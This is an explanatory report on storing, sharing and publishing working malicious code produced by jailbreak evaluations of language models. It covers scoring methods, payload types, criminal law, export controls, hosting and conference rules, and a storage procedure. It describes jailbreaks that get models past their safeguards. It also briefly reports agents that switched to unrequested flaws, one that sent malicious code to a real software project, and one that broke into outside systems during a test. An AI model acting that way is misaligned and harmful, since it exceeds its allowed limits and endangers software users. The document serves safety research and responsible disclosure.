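# Storing and releasing working malicious code from jailbreak evaluations

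## What a jailbreak study leaves behind

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code on request. Model developers train them to refuse some requests, including requests for malicious software, and often add filters to block what the training misses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what these safeguards should make it refuse. Researchers look for jailbreaks to learn how well the safeguards work. When they test requests for malicious software, a successful jailbreak leaves them with malicious code that sometimes works.

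When a jailbreak evaluation produces working malicious code, the researchers have to decide where to keep it, who may see it and whether to publish it. Other researchers need to see the code to check the result, but anyone who obtains it may be able to use it. Specialists disagree about which concern should weigh more.

### From prompt to score

A jailbreak evaluation of malicious code starts from a list of requests, for example for a program that records keystrokes or one that floods a network with traffic. Researchers write the requests themselves or take them from public collections. Young and Moody (2026) counted thirteen such collections in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. The researchers send each request to the model, with or without a jailbreak, and save the output. Some studies test a chatbot that only returns text, and others test an agent, which is a model connected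 to tools for creating files, running commands and reading the results.

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, followed the whole route from request to running program. They gave 182 malicious requests to coding agents that started in an empty folder, and put each result through four checks:

- A second language model, acting as judge, read the result and decided whether the agent had refused.
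- If it had not, the same judge decided whether the result could cause harm.
- Standard programming tools checked the harmful code for syntax errors.
- A separate agent ran the code in a container, an isolated software environment, and recorded whether it finished without an error.

On average, the agents complied with 61% of the requests. They produced harmful code for 58%, code free of syntax errors for 52%, and code that ran to the end for 27%.

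The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that produced the harmful result being tested for, so it means little unless the reader knows what counted as success. Saha and colleagues reported 58%, counting any output that the judge called harmful. The same experiment would have given 27% if they had counted only code that ran. *MOCHA* (2025), a test built on malicious coding requests spread over several messages, uses an even wider definition, which counts explanations that could help an attacker as well as code.

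### Reading the code or running it

Many studies judge the code by reading it, without running it. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used eleven jailbreak methods to turn 320 hand-written requests into 3,520 prompts, which they tried on 29 models. Judge models scored each answer that was not a refusal from 1 (an irrelevant reply) to 4 (a full description with well-developed code). Reading takes little effort and avoids running malware on the laboratory's machines, but it is error-prone. When three experts labelled 300 of the answers by hand, the best judge model matched their labels exactly on 68%.

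Newer judges do better. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the safety organisation FAR.AI, combined three automated scores. The combination agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 answers, but it missed 24% of the real successes, or 11% on cyber requests. The human labellers also only read the answers, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate.

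A second test by Saha and colleagues shows how much this matters. They gave agents a malicious program with a gap in it and asked them to fill the gap. The judge called 71% of the results harmful, but only 4% ran. Many agents had failed to make the edit properly, so their files looked dangerous but did nothing.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers much worse, which used to be a more general reason to doubt jailbroken code. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on mathematics fell by as much as 92%. The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes early malware from a jailbroken ChatGPT with frequent errors that people had to correct by hand before the attacks worked. This reason for doubt has weakened as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured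 an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. It used general benchmarks, so its figures do not give the share of malware that would run, but a team testing current models should expect more of its outputs to work than Saha and colleagues saw.

Running without an error is still a weak test, because a program that should encrypt a victim's files but does nothing also runs without an error. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for AI agents, describes a stricter check in which a separate verifier for each type of malicious behaviour tests for the expected effect in a controlled environment, with a local stand-in for the attacker's server. Exploits are code that uses a specific flaw in a specific piece of software. To test them, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) hid a secret value where only code that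 had broken through the target's protection could read it.

Stricter checks like these separate code that merely looks malicious from a working payload, which is model-written malicious code that has run in a test and performed its harmful function.

### How a working payload differs from harmful text

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) calls executable code "a ready-to-run weapon" and contrasts it with security knowledge, which a person must still apply. Someone who reads an explanation of ransomware has to choose the methods, then write, test and fix the program. With a working payload, that work is already done, so someone who could not write or read the code can copy it and run it.

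No one can recall malicious code once it has been released. A model developer can repair a safeguard so that the old jailbreak stops working, but the code it already produced still works without the model.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that an attacker with a finished exploit must still find targets, deliver the code and avoid detection. But a leaked payload removes the need to write the exploit, which they say has historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise.

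Safeguards also seem weaker against requests for code. In their review of prompt collections, Young and Moody report their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but complied more often with the matching requests for programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models.

### What stays on disk

Evaluation software saves most of this material by default. Inspect's *Log Files*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes a log for every task, containing the inputs, outputs, message history, scores and aggregate results. The log also keeps the raw requests and replies for the first few calls to each model and every call that failed. An interrupted run also leaves a log, and a retry writes a new file beside the old one. Teams can send these logs to cloud storage.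 A single payload may therefore be in an output folder, a message history, a raw record and the log of an abandoned run, and deleting the output folder removes only one of these copies.

The materials differ in their risks and uses. In the table below, "transcript" means the full record of a model's messages, commands and outputs during a test.

| Material | What an attacker could do with it | What another researcher needs it for |
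|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reuse the ones that worked and get new malicious code from the same model, or adapt them to another | Repeating the test, and seeing whether a newer model still fails it |
| Outputs | Run the working payloads and repair the broken ones | Checking that the code does what the study says it does |
| Transcripts | Copy code out of them, or follow the steps that led to an exploit | Seeing where the safeguard failed and how much help the model had |
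| Test environments | Practise on a ready-made vulnerable target | Running the code under the same conditions, since an exploit may fail on another software version |
| Judge scores | Use them as an index to the outputs that work | Measuring the judge's errors against human labels |
| Aggregate results | Pick the model with the weakest safeguards | Comparing models and checking the arithmetic |

Failed attempts belong in the inventory too. Wang and colleagues warn that skilled attackers could turn an agent's partial exploit attempt into a working exploit, so the transcript of a failed attempt may still be worth stealing.

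Automation increases the amount of harmful material a study leaves behind. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 1,315, 620 and 1,282 confirmed harmful answers from three models. The answers cover many kinds of harm besides code, and an attacking model obtained them without a human expert. A team working at that scale will probably store much of its harmful material before anyone has looked at it.

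### Three kinds of payload

Generic malware does not depend on any particular flaw. A keystroke recorder or a program that encrypts files will work on most suitable machines once somebody runs it. Similar programs have circulated for decades, and no single company can issue a fix that stops them all.

An exploit for a long-patched flaw, which security specialists call an N-day, attacks software that the affected vendor (its maker or maintainer) has already repaired. The exploit still works on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix, so the age of a fix is a poor guide to how many machines are safe. The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed, can be long. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and they name industrial control systems and medical devices among the equipment that is slow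 or difficult to patch.

An exploit for an unpatched flaw is the most dangerous of these, because users have no fix to install. A flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about is called a zero-day. A jailbreak study could plausibly produce a zero-day exploit, because Anthropic has reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in real open-source software.

Teams also collect proofs of concept, pieces of code that show an attack is possible, whether or not they are ready for real use. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept may show only that an attacker can reach a flaw, not that the flaw can be used to do harm. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview wrote code that crashed Firefox's browser engine for 14 of 18 patched flaws, and full exploits for 8. Code that only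 causes a crash is not a working payload, but if the flaw has no fix, an attacker can still learn from the code where to look.

A team cannot reliably tell from its request which kind of payload the model produced. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents had to exploit one given flaw. Mythos Preview reached the hidden value in 226 cases, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached it in 210 cases and used a different flaw in 90 of them. These were not jailbreaks, because the researchers had permission to run the models with the safety filters off, but a jailbroken agent may well switch flaws in the same way. A team that asked only for exploits of old flaws could therefore find a zero-day among its outputs.

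A team can sort exploits by running each one on the software before and after the fix. Xiao and colleagues counted an exploit only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one. An exploit that works on both probably uses some other flaw, so the team should try it on the current release before treating it as old.

### Who has a stake

The possible victims have the most to lose, and they usually do not know the study exists. A hospital with a device it cannot update depends on researchers it has never met to keep an exploit for that device from leaking. Affected vendors need the technical details early enough to write a fix, and before other people get them.

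Model developers want the prompts and transcripts so they can repair their safeguards. Timm and colleagues gave unredacted transcripts privately to the companies whose models had failed. Those companies also have a commercial interest in how the results look, which is one reason other researchers want enough material to check a study without relying on the developer or the original team.

Defenders, such as a company's security staff or an antivirus maker, can use a real exploit to judge how serious a flaw is, decide which fix to install first and test whether a protection works. The research staff risk infecting their own network, breaking a law or a contract, or becoming a target for thieves who want the collection.

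### An invented study

In an invented example, a research team makes 400 jailbreak attempts against a language model, each asking for malicious code. The team runs the resulting code in an isolated environment and counts a payload as working only if the harmful effect occurs. It gets 120 working payloads, one from each successful attempt, so its attack success rate is 30%. This is close to the result of the empty-folder test by Saha and colleagues, where 27% of requests produced running code, although the invented team's standard is stricter.

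The 120 payloads fall into three groups:

- 100 are generic malicious scripts that depend on no particular flaw.
- 15 exploit flaws that the affected vendors patched long ago.
- 5 exploit flaws for which no patch exists.

The five make up about 4% of the payloads and could do more damage than the other 115 together. The remaining 280 attempts produced refusals, explanations and code that failed its test. The failed code is also in the team's logs, and some of it may need only a small repair to work.

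## What the law, model developers, code hosts and conferences require

A research team running a jailbreak study can break a rule when it asks a model for malware, when it passes the code to a colleague, or when it publishes. Much depends on whether the team has arranged things like the model developer's permission or a written plan in advance, because these are hard to obtain afterwards.

### Criminal law

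Many countries punish people for making or supplying tools for computer crime, even if nobody uses the tools. The common model is Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention. Article 7 of Directive 2013/40 sets a similar minimum for the European Union. The wording of national laws varies, including between Britain and Germany.

| Law | Acts covered | State of mind | Position of research |
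|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making, procuring, distributing or possessing a program designed mainly for computer crime | Intent that someone use it for such a crime | Article 6 excludes work such as authorised testing or protection of a system |
| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | Making, procuring or distributing such a program, but not merely possessing it | Intent that someone use it for such a crime | The preamble recognises security testing as a legitimate purpose |
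| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying or obtaining any "article" | Intent, or for supply, a belief that criminal use is likely | The offences contain no express exception for research |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is a listed computer crime | Preparing such a crime | A 2009 court ruling protects general-purpose security tools |

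The requirement of criminal intent protects most research. A team that generates malware to measure a model's safeguards, and runs it only on its own isolated machines, does not intend anyone to commit a crime with it. The EU's lawmakers accepted that people might build tools well suited to attacks for legitimate reasons, so they required direct intent in the directive to avoid criminalizing them.

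Supplying code is legally riskier than making it, especially in the United Kingdom. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for certain computer offences, even if the supplier doesn't want the offence to happen. The definition of "article" reproduced in UNODC's *3A Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence* includes any program or data held in electronic form, so it covers source code. A researcher who posts working ransomware on a public site, expecting criminals to use it, could therefore commit an offence even if the purpose is scientific.

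Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, lists questions for judging whether criminal use was likely, including whether the developer made the article solely for crime and whether people widely use it for lawful work. On both questions, code that a model wrote because a prompt asked for malware is harder to defend than a commercial testing tool.

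An author who writes in the ethics statement that conferences ask for that criminals will probably use the published code has recorded the belief that section 3A describes. Acknowledging that misuse is possible is much safer, but a team that believes misuse is likely should not count on its research purpose as a defence.

Receiving code can also be an offence. The *Police and Justice Act 2006* created section 3A, and its official notes describe an offence of obtaining an article in order to supply it for crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The *Serious Crime Act 2015* extended this to people who obtain an article to use in a crime themselves. A colleague who receives a payload to check a result has neither purpose.

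Section 202c of the German Criminal Code worried German security specialists when it became law in 2007, because attackers can also use many ordinary testing tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a program's developer must have intended it for crime, and that being usable for crime is not enough. The ruling helps the maker of a network scanner more than it helps a jailbreak team, whose payloads are designed as malware. The offence also requires that the accused be preparing a crime, so the team has to rely on not doing so.

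Recent legal reforms mostly protect researchers who look for flaws in other people's systems. In December 2025 Portugal exempted good-faith researchers from punishment for unauthorised access if they promptly report what they find and meet other conditions, including not installing malware. The same month the UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. Germany's justice ministry drafted a similar protection in 2024, but parliament did not pass it before the February 2025 election. These measures would do little to protect a team that generates malicious code and runs it on its own machines, because the team has not entered anyone else's system.

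The invented team should therefore write down its purpose, where the code will run and who may receive it before it begins. A dated plan would be useful evidence if an investigator later found 120 pieces of working malware on a university server. If the team's members or servers are in several countries, it needs legal advice for each one.

### When export controls apply

Export controls can apply to code even if nobody has a criminal purpose. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" in 2013. The term covers software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to extract or change data or to run outside instructions. The EU and the United States have put the controls into their own rules.

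The Wassenaar list covers systems made to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A single exploit written by a model therefore often falls outside these controls, but they may cover an automated system that produces exploits on demand, or detailed instructions for developing them. Since 2017 the technology controls have exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response, so a researcher can usually send technical details of a flaw to a foreign vendor without a licence.

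Published research is generally exempt from export controls. Under the Wassenaar rules, software and technology are in the public domain if anyone may pass them on without restriction. US rules follow the same principle and also exempt material submitted to a conference or journal for publication.

A gated release, in which only approved people receive the material, does not fit this exemption because the recipients usually promise not to share it. Sending a controlled tool privately to a trusted researcher abroad may therefore require a licence, even though posting the same tool on a public website may be exempt. Under US rules, giving controlled source code to a foreign national in the United States can also count as an export. Avoiding a licence application is a bad reason to publish a dangerous tool. A team that plans restricted sharing should ask its export office early, because getting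 a licence can take longer than the study.

### Model developers' terms

Jailbreaking usually breaks the contract under which a team uses a commercial model. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits users from bypassing its safeguards to obtain harmful output unless they have prior authorisation. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass safety measures. Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, dated December 2024, also forbids bypassing safety filters, but Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific work. Developers revise these terms often, so a team should save a copy of the version in force when it tests.

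Breaking a model developer's terms is not necessarily a crime. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which can stop a study partway through and prevent the team from repeating its tests. Developers watch for requests that look like attacks, and an automated system may close the account before anyone reads the team's explanation.

Written permission, such as Wang and colleagues had for their exploit tests, avoids most of this. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests how far models get in exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, used Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement. Such an agreement can restrict publication, and the developer has an interest in how its model looks, so before signing, a team should settle who decides what to publish.

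Models that a team can download and run itself raise fewer problems, because the team has no account to lose. Some come under standard open-source licences with no rules on use, but others restrict it. Meta's policy for its Llama 3.2 models, for example, prohibits creating malware and deliberately getting around safety measures.

A breach of terms does not automatically bar a paper from a conference. USENIX, which runs computing conferences, expected authors submitting to its 2026 security symposium to have weighed the risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate. It also accepted that they might have reasons to leave some of the justification out of the paper.

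### GitHub and Hugging Face

GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, allows working exploits for research. Its current rules grew out of a dispute in March 2021, when security researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released fixes about a week earlier, but attackers were breaking into servers whose owners had not yet installed them. GitHub removed the code within hours. Critics accused GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its owner, and said it would not have removed code that targeted another vendor's product. GitHub answered that the code endangered people during an active attack.

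GitHub consulted its users and published new rules that June. The rules explicitly allow dual-use material, meaning material that can serve both defence and attack, including research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. They forbid using GitHub to carry out an unlawful attack, such as by delivering malware to victims or controlling infected machines. If criminals abuse a research repository very widely, GitHub may put it behind a login or, as a last resort, remove it.

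The hypothetical team could probably post all 120 payloads without breaking GitHub's rules. But GitHub's permission would not change the team's legal position under section 3A or show that posting the code is wise.

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, has a stricter written rule. Its content policy bars material designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorised access to a system. Read literally, this covers any dataset of working payloads, whatever the uploader's purpose, so a team should ask the company before uploading one.

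Hugging Face hosts some material close to what its rules prohibit. Lee and Brumley released their test code and environments as open source and posted transcripts from eight publicly available models on Hugging Face. Only one of those models achieved full code execution, on one of 41 flaws. Mythos Preview achieved it on 18, but its transcripts are not in the release, so most of the successful runs are missing.

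### What conferences ask for

Four conferences publish much of the leading academic work on computer security: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Their calls for papers, which set out what authors must submit, cover both ethics and artifacts (the code, data or other material behind a paper's results). The 2026 rules differed considerably between conferences.

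| Conference | Ethics statement in 2026 | Artifacts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required from every paper | Required at submission, unless the authors justify withholding them |
| IEEE S&P | Required from every paper, but may read "None" | Strongly encouraged |
| CCS | Required if the work raises ethical concerns | Required within three days of submission, unless the authors justify withholding them |
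| NDSS | Optional, but authors must address possible harms | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |

USENIX asked for the most detailed ethics statement. Authors had to identify everyone the work might affect, describe the harms they had reduced and those they had not, and explain separately why they did the research and why they chose to publish it. USENIX also recognised that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. Approval from a university ethics board was not a substitute, because such boards may know little about security research. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) recommends starting this work as soon as the research goals are clear, while the team can still change its methods, which in a jailbreak study means before the model has written any malware.

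The other conferences can also reject harmful papers. Under the rules in *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, a research ethics committee examined papers that reviewers flagged and could recommend rejection. Authors who had found a vulnerability had to report it by the deadline for responding to reviewers, except in unusual cases. NDSS reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific merit.

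#### Justifying a withheld artifact

At USENIX and CCS, authors who want to withhold code must give their reasons in an open science appendix. Both conferences recognise the danger of releasing attack methods too early. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* also encourages authors to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions. Reviewers can reject a paper if they cannot assess a central claim without the missing material and do not find the reasons convincing.

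The 2026 call for artifacts from USENIX was stricter still. If reviewers did not accept the justification for withholding material, authors had to share it or lose their place. The call listed zero-day exploits as something authors might have ethical grounds to withhold. Authors who withheld a dangerous file still had to publish everything harmless, and could lose their acceptance for restricting it. For sensitive items, USENIX recommended the restricted-access feature of a permanent archive such as Zenodo. GitHub did not qualify because USENIX wanted permanent storage.

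The 2026 wording let authors withhold an attack method until defences were in place. The invented team would need a different argument for withholding each group of payloads under that wording. The five exploits for unpatched flaws would be the easiest to justify. For the 15 exploits of patched flaws, the team would have to show that many machines still lack the fix. The 100 generic scripts would be the hardest to justify, because there is no fix to wait for and so the team could not name a date after which release becomes safe. Whatever it withholds, the team would still have to publish its harmless testing software and summary results.

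Reviewers may want to see payloads that a team withholds from the public, but files sent to a conference can leak. HotCRP, the website that handles submissions for many conferences, reported in *Security notice 202601* (2026) that an attacker downloaded the papers and attachments of about 500 submissions to CCS 2026 on 16 January 2026. The flaw let any author download other submissions' documents, though not choose which submission. CCS had promised to keep artifacts strictly confidential, and the leak did not require any reviewer to break that promise. A team should not attach a working exploit to a submission, and should arrange private checking some other way.

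#### Changes for 2027

Teams starting now will submit under the rules for USENIX's 2027 symposium, which make the ethics appendix optional but strongly encouraged. USENIX expects most papers to need little ethical analysis and wants to concentrate on those with new or serious risks, which would surely include a study that produced working exploits. The open-science appendix remains compulsory. USENIX now accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for not publishing an artifact, with no mention of waiting for defences, so the 100 generic scripts fit that exception better than they did in 2026. It still asks authors to show unpublished artifacts to reviewers where possible, which makes the HotCRP theft more worrying.

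IEEE S&P has moved slightly the other way. Its 2027 call, *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, requires authors to complete an ethics field when they register a paper. Those who answer "None" should preferably explain how they reached that view, and those who develop new attack tools should discuss in detail how people could misuse them. NDSS has kept its ethics section optional.

### What authors of attack agents report

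*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) examines how well researchers meet such expectations by auditing 54 papers published from 2023 to 2026. Each paper presents a language-model agent that breaks into computer systems, choosing and carrying out the steps itself. Thirty-five of the papers came from a database search, and the other 19 were found among papers that cited two early works in the field. Happe coded each paper on eleven points drawn from the 2026 conference rules and the Menlo Report, a US guide to ethics in computer research. Two language models coded the papers again as a check, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements.

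Happe and Cito found that 57% of the papers recognised that someone could misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. They counted three kinds of measure: reporting a vulnerability or safeguard bypass, withholding or gating the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Of the 31 papers that recognised the risk of misuse, 24 reported none of these measures.

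91% of the papers described at least one precaution, such as isolating the agent or having a person approve its commands. These precautions guard against accidents during the experiment, but anyone who later downloads the agent can remove them.

Authors published the source code in 39% of the papers and printed attack prompts without the full code in another 11%. They withheld the code or restricted access to it for stated security reasons in only 7%, and did not mention availability in the remaining 43%. Authors who released code or prompts acknowledged the risk of misuse more often (70%) than those who did not (44%). In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentions telling the model's developer.

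The size of the gap depends on what counts as a safety measure. Including general security advice raises the share of papers offering some protection from 15% to 33%. Happe and Cito also made a very generous estimate that treats every unexplained decision not to release code as a safety measure and every laboratory precaution as a sign that the authors recognised misuse. On that count, 96% recognised the danger and 70% acted on it. The true figure is probably well below 70%, since researchers often keep code private for other reasons, such as a commercial plan or unfinished documentation. But 15% may be too low, because the audit records only what authors wrote, and some may have warned a developer without mentioning it.

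The audit is only indirect evidence about jailbreak studies, because Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, capability evaluations and systems that only generate exploits, which cover most of the work in this field. Researchers build attack agents on purpose and often want others to use them. A jailbreak team's payloads are by-products of a measurement, so the team can more easily publish its results without them. Jailbreak researchers may therefore withhold more, but the audit cannot show whether they do.

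### Whether the rules reward documentation over mitigation

Happe and Cito predict that the gap may survive the 2026 rules, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harm without preventing it. The wording of the rules partly supports this prediction. USENIX required authors to list harms that remained unaddressed, so an author could comply by admitting to them. The duty to report vulnerabilities applies only to studies that find some, and only one of the 54 papers reported a new one. A team that produced 100 generic scripts could identify every possible victim, publish the scripts and still have a complete ethics statement.

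Reviewers have more influence than the prediction assumes, because they can reject a complete statement if they dislike the decision it defends. The prediction also fits generic malware better than exploits for unreported flaws, because the duty to report vulnerabilities requires action and no comparable duty exists for generic malware. That duty would apply to the invented team's five exploits for unpatched flaws if the vendors did not already know about the flaws.

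The artifact rules have a stronger effect than the ethics statements, and they favour release. At USENIX and CCS, an author who publishes working malware has met the open-science requirement, while an author who withholds it must persuade the reviewers. This makes sense for most research, where secrecy hides mistakes, but for working payloads it puts the burden of proof on the more cautious team. Happe and Cito want the rules to require authors to address release conditions and help for defenders, so that teams that publish would also have to explain their decision.

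Most of the 54 papers appeared before the 2026 rules, so the audit cannot show whether those rules changed anyone's behaviour. Repeating the audit on papers accepted in 2026 would be a fair test, especially if they included jailbreak studies.

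## Storing working code and keeping it from getting out

A research team can decide not to publish a payload and still lose control of it. In August 2025 researchers at New York University (NYU) uploaded prototype ransomware to a public scanning service, and a security company announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware. In July 2026 an AI agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent malicious code to a real software project. Nobody broke into an archive in either case, so a team has to think about the copies that ordinary software makes and its test machines' network connections as well as the archive itself.

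### The storage procedure

The six steps below adapt common practice among malware researchers to model-written code. Recording comes before encryption so that nobody has to open the archive just to find out what is in it.

#### Step 1: Decide whether to keep the code

A team may need to keep a payload to let someone check the result, to help a vendor write a fix, or to repeat a test after finding a scoring error. If none of these applies, the team should complete the record in step 2 and delete the code so that it can't leak from the archive. In countries that restrict possession of malicious code, the law is another reason to keep less.

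A team should not delete a payload on the assumption that it can generate it again, because a model rarely writes the same program twice and its developer may retire it. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the NYU prototype, reports that no two programs were identical across all the experiments, even when the prompts were the same.

The hypothetical team keeps all 120 payloads until peer review ends, since a reviewer may question any of them. It then keeps a random sample of 20 generic scripts and deletes the other 80. It keeps the five exploits for unpatched flaws for as long as the affected vendors need them. The team also has to decide what to do with the failed code from the other 280 attempts.

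#### Step 2: Record what the code is

The record starts with a hash, a short string that a program computes from the file. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, so the team can tell later whether it still has the file it tested. This also makes hashes useful as evidence for outsiders.

The team also records the exact model version, a reference to the prompt, and the test result. The prompt itself belongs in a separate store, so that someone who steals the records does not also get a jailbreak that works. Here is the record for one of the invented team's five most dangerous payloads:

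| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payload | P-117, from attempt 304 of 400 |
| Group | Exploit for a flaw with no patch |
| SHA-256 hash | All 64 characters, computed before encryption |
| Model | Exact version name, settings and date of the request |
| Prompt | Reference J-304, in the separate prompt store |
| Affected software | Code T-03, with the name in a separate list |
| Test result | Harmful effect occurred in the isolated environment, on the current release |
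| Location | Archive B, on encrypted disk 2 |
| Other known copies | Evaluation log for attempt 304, and the model developer's own logs |
| Access | Two named people, who must open it together |
| Deletion | 30 days after the vendor confirms its fix, with a review every three months until then |

This record gives a code in place of the software's name because a collection of such records would help a thief choose what to steal. The "other known copies" field takes the most effort to fill in, but the team can't delete every copy without it.

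#### Step 3: Lock the code in an archive that cannot run by accident

Malware researchers often exchange samples in ZIP archives with the password "infected". The custom is so well established that the scanning service VirusTotal tries this password on compressed files, according to its documentation page *Private Scanning*. The password keeps anyone from starting the malware with a careless double-click and usually stops antivirus software from deleting the sample. It does not keep the contents secret, because it is widely known in the field.

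The team needs to encrypt the archive strongly with a long random password and keep that password in a password manager, away from the archive. Ordinary ZIP encryption leaves file names readable, so the names should be neutral, such as "P-117". Changing a script's extension to ".txt" before archiving adds a little more protection, because if someone extracts the file and double-clicks it, the computer will normally open it in a text editor instead of running it.

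#### Step 4: Separate it from ordinary files and backups

If an automatic backup runs before the team has encrypted a payload, it will keep a readable copy, perhaps for years. The team should therefore save payloads from the start to a dedicated encrypted disk that the normal backup system doesn't cover. If losing the collection would ruin the study, the team can make one extra copy on a second encrypted disk and list it in the records.

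Software for tracking changes to code causes a similar problem. Git, the most widely used, keeps old versions, so if a researcher commits a payload by mistake and deletes it the next day, it stays in the project's history, and anyone who copies the whole project gets it.

Virtual machines, simulated computers that run inside a real one, can also preserve payloads. Raz and colleagues reset theirs between experiments by restoring a snapshot, a saved state of the whole machine. A snapshot from before the test is clean, but a researcher who takes one afterwards to study the damage also saves the malware.

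#### Step 5: Limit access and log it

Only people whose current work requires the payloads should be able to open the archive, and each should have a personal account. With a shared password, the team can't tell who opened which files. The team should revoke people's access when they leave the project, which happens regularly at universities as students graduate.

If a payload turns up somewhere else, the team can use a log of every opening to see who had opened it and when. The log won't stop an authorised person from taking a copy. It should be on a system that the archive's users can't edit. For the five exploits without a patch, the invented team splits the password between two people, so neither can open the archive alone.

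#### Step 6: Set a deletion date

Without a deletion date and a named person responsible for it, payloads tend to stay on a disk after everyone who understood them has left. The date can depend on an event, such as a vendor's fix or the end of peer review, but it needs regular review in case the event never happens.

Encryption makes deletion easier. If the team destroys every copy of the password, all the encrypted copies become useless, including any the team has forgotten. The team still has to find and delete readable copies in logs and backups one by one.

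A team should keep its records, access logs and network logs longer than the payloads, because it may discover a leak long after it happened. In August 2026 Anthropic (2026) found from saved transcripts that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a test in January. If the transcripts had been deleted early, that evidence would have been lost. A team that has removed the payloads from its transcripts can safely keep the rest for longer. Universities and funders may also require researchers to keep data for several years, so the team should ask them whether keeping the records and hashes is enough.

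### Copies outside the archive

Several companies may have received a payload before the team encrypts it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer's logs may contain every prompt and answer. Providers commonly keep such logs for a limited time to detect abuse, and may keep suspicious requests longer. The team can't delete these copies, but when it asks for permission to test, it can also ask how long they will be kept.

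When a team uses a commercial language model to score its results, it sends each piece of malicious code to another company, the model's provider. The invented team has 400 answers to score, so it would send at least 400 requests, and twice as many if it asked separately about refusal and harm, as Saha and colleagues did. The provider may also close the team's account over these requests.

Alternatively, the team can run a publicly downloadable model as the judge on its own hardware. No code then leaves the laboratory, but the team has to check the local judge against human labels, because it may make more mistakes than the best commercial models. A team could also use the local judge for everything that ran successfully and send only refusals and plain explanations to a hosted judge.

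Even a fully local study can leave unexpected copies of malicious code. Raz and colleagues ran their models on their own server, and their prototype executed the generated code in memory without writing it to disk. But a gateway program stored every request to the model and every reply for later analysis. A search for scripts on only the test machine's disk would have missed the copies in the gateway's records.

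Cloud synchronisation spreads files without anyone sending them. If a researcher saves a payload in a folder that Dropbox or OneDrive watches, the program uploads it and may copy it to every other linked device. These services also keep deleted files for a time. Pasting code into a chat program or shared notebook to ask a colleague a question also creates copies.

Antivirus software can also leak payloads, because many products automatically upload suspicious files they have not seen before, such as newly generated malware, to the manufacturer. Turning off this feature on staff laptops would weaken their protection against real attacks, so it is better to turn it off only on the isolated test machines and never to move an unencrypted payload to a laptop.

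Some organisations also forward suspicious files to scanning services automatically. ThreatDown's *Accidental VirusTotal upload is a valuable reminder* describes a warning from Germany's federal cybersecurity office about semi-automated uploads to VirusTotal, some of which contained confidential documents. A researcher who emails a payload to a colleague at such an organisation could cause an upload that neither intended.

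### Who receives a file uploaded to VirusTotal

The website VirusTotal checks files with more than 70 antivirus scanners and website-blocking services. A jailbreak team might use it to check whether antivirus software recognises a payload. But VirusTotal is meant to share threats among defenders, and uploading a file shares more than the scan result, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. Its paid Private Scanning service prevents most of this sharing.

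| Recipient | Standard upload | Private Scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Results, including antivirus verdicts | Detailed report without antivirus verdicts |
| Antivirus partners | Results, and tools for finding and obtaining harmful files | Nothing |
| Public VirusTotal community | Scan report | Nothing |
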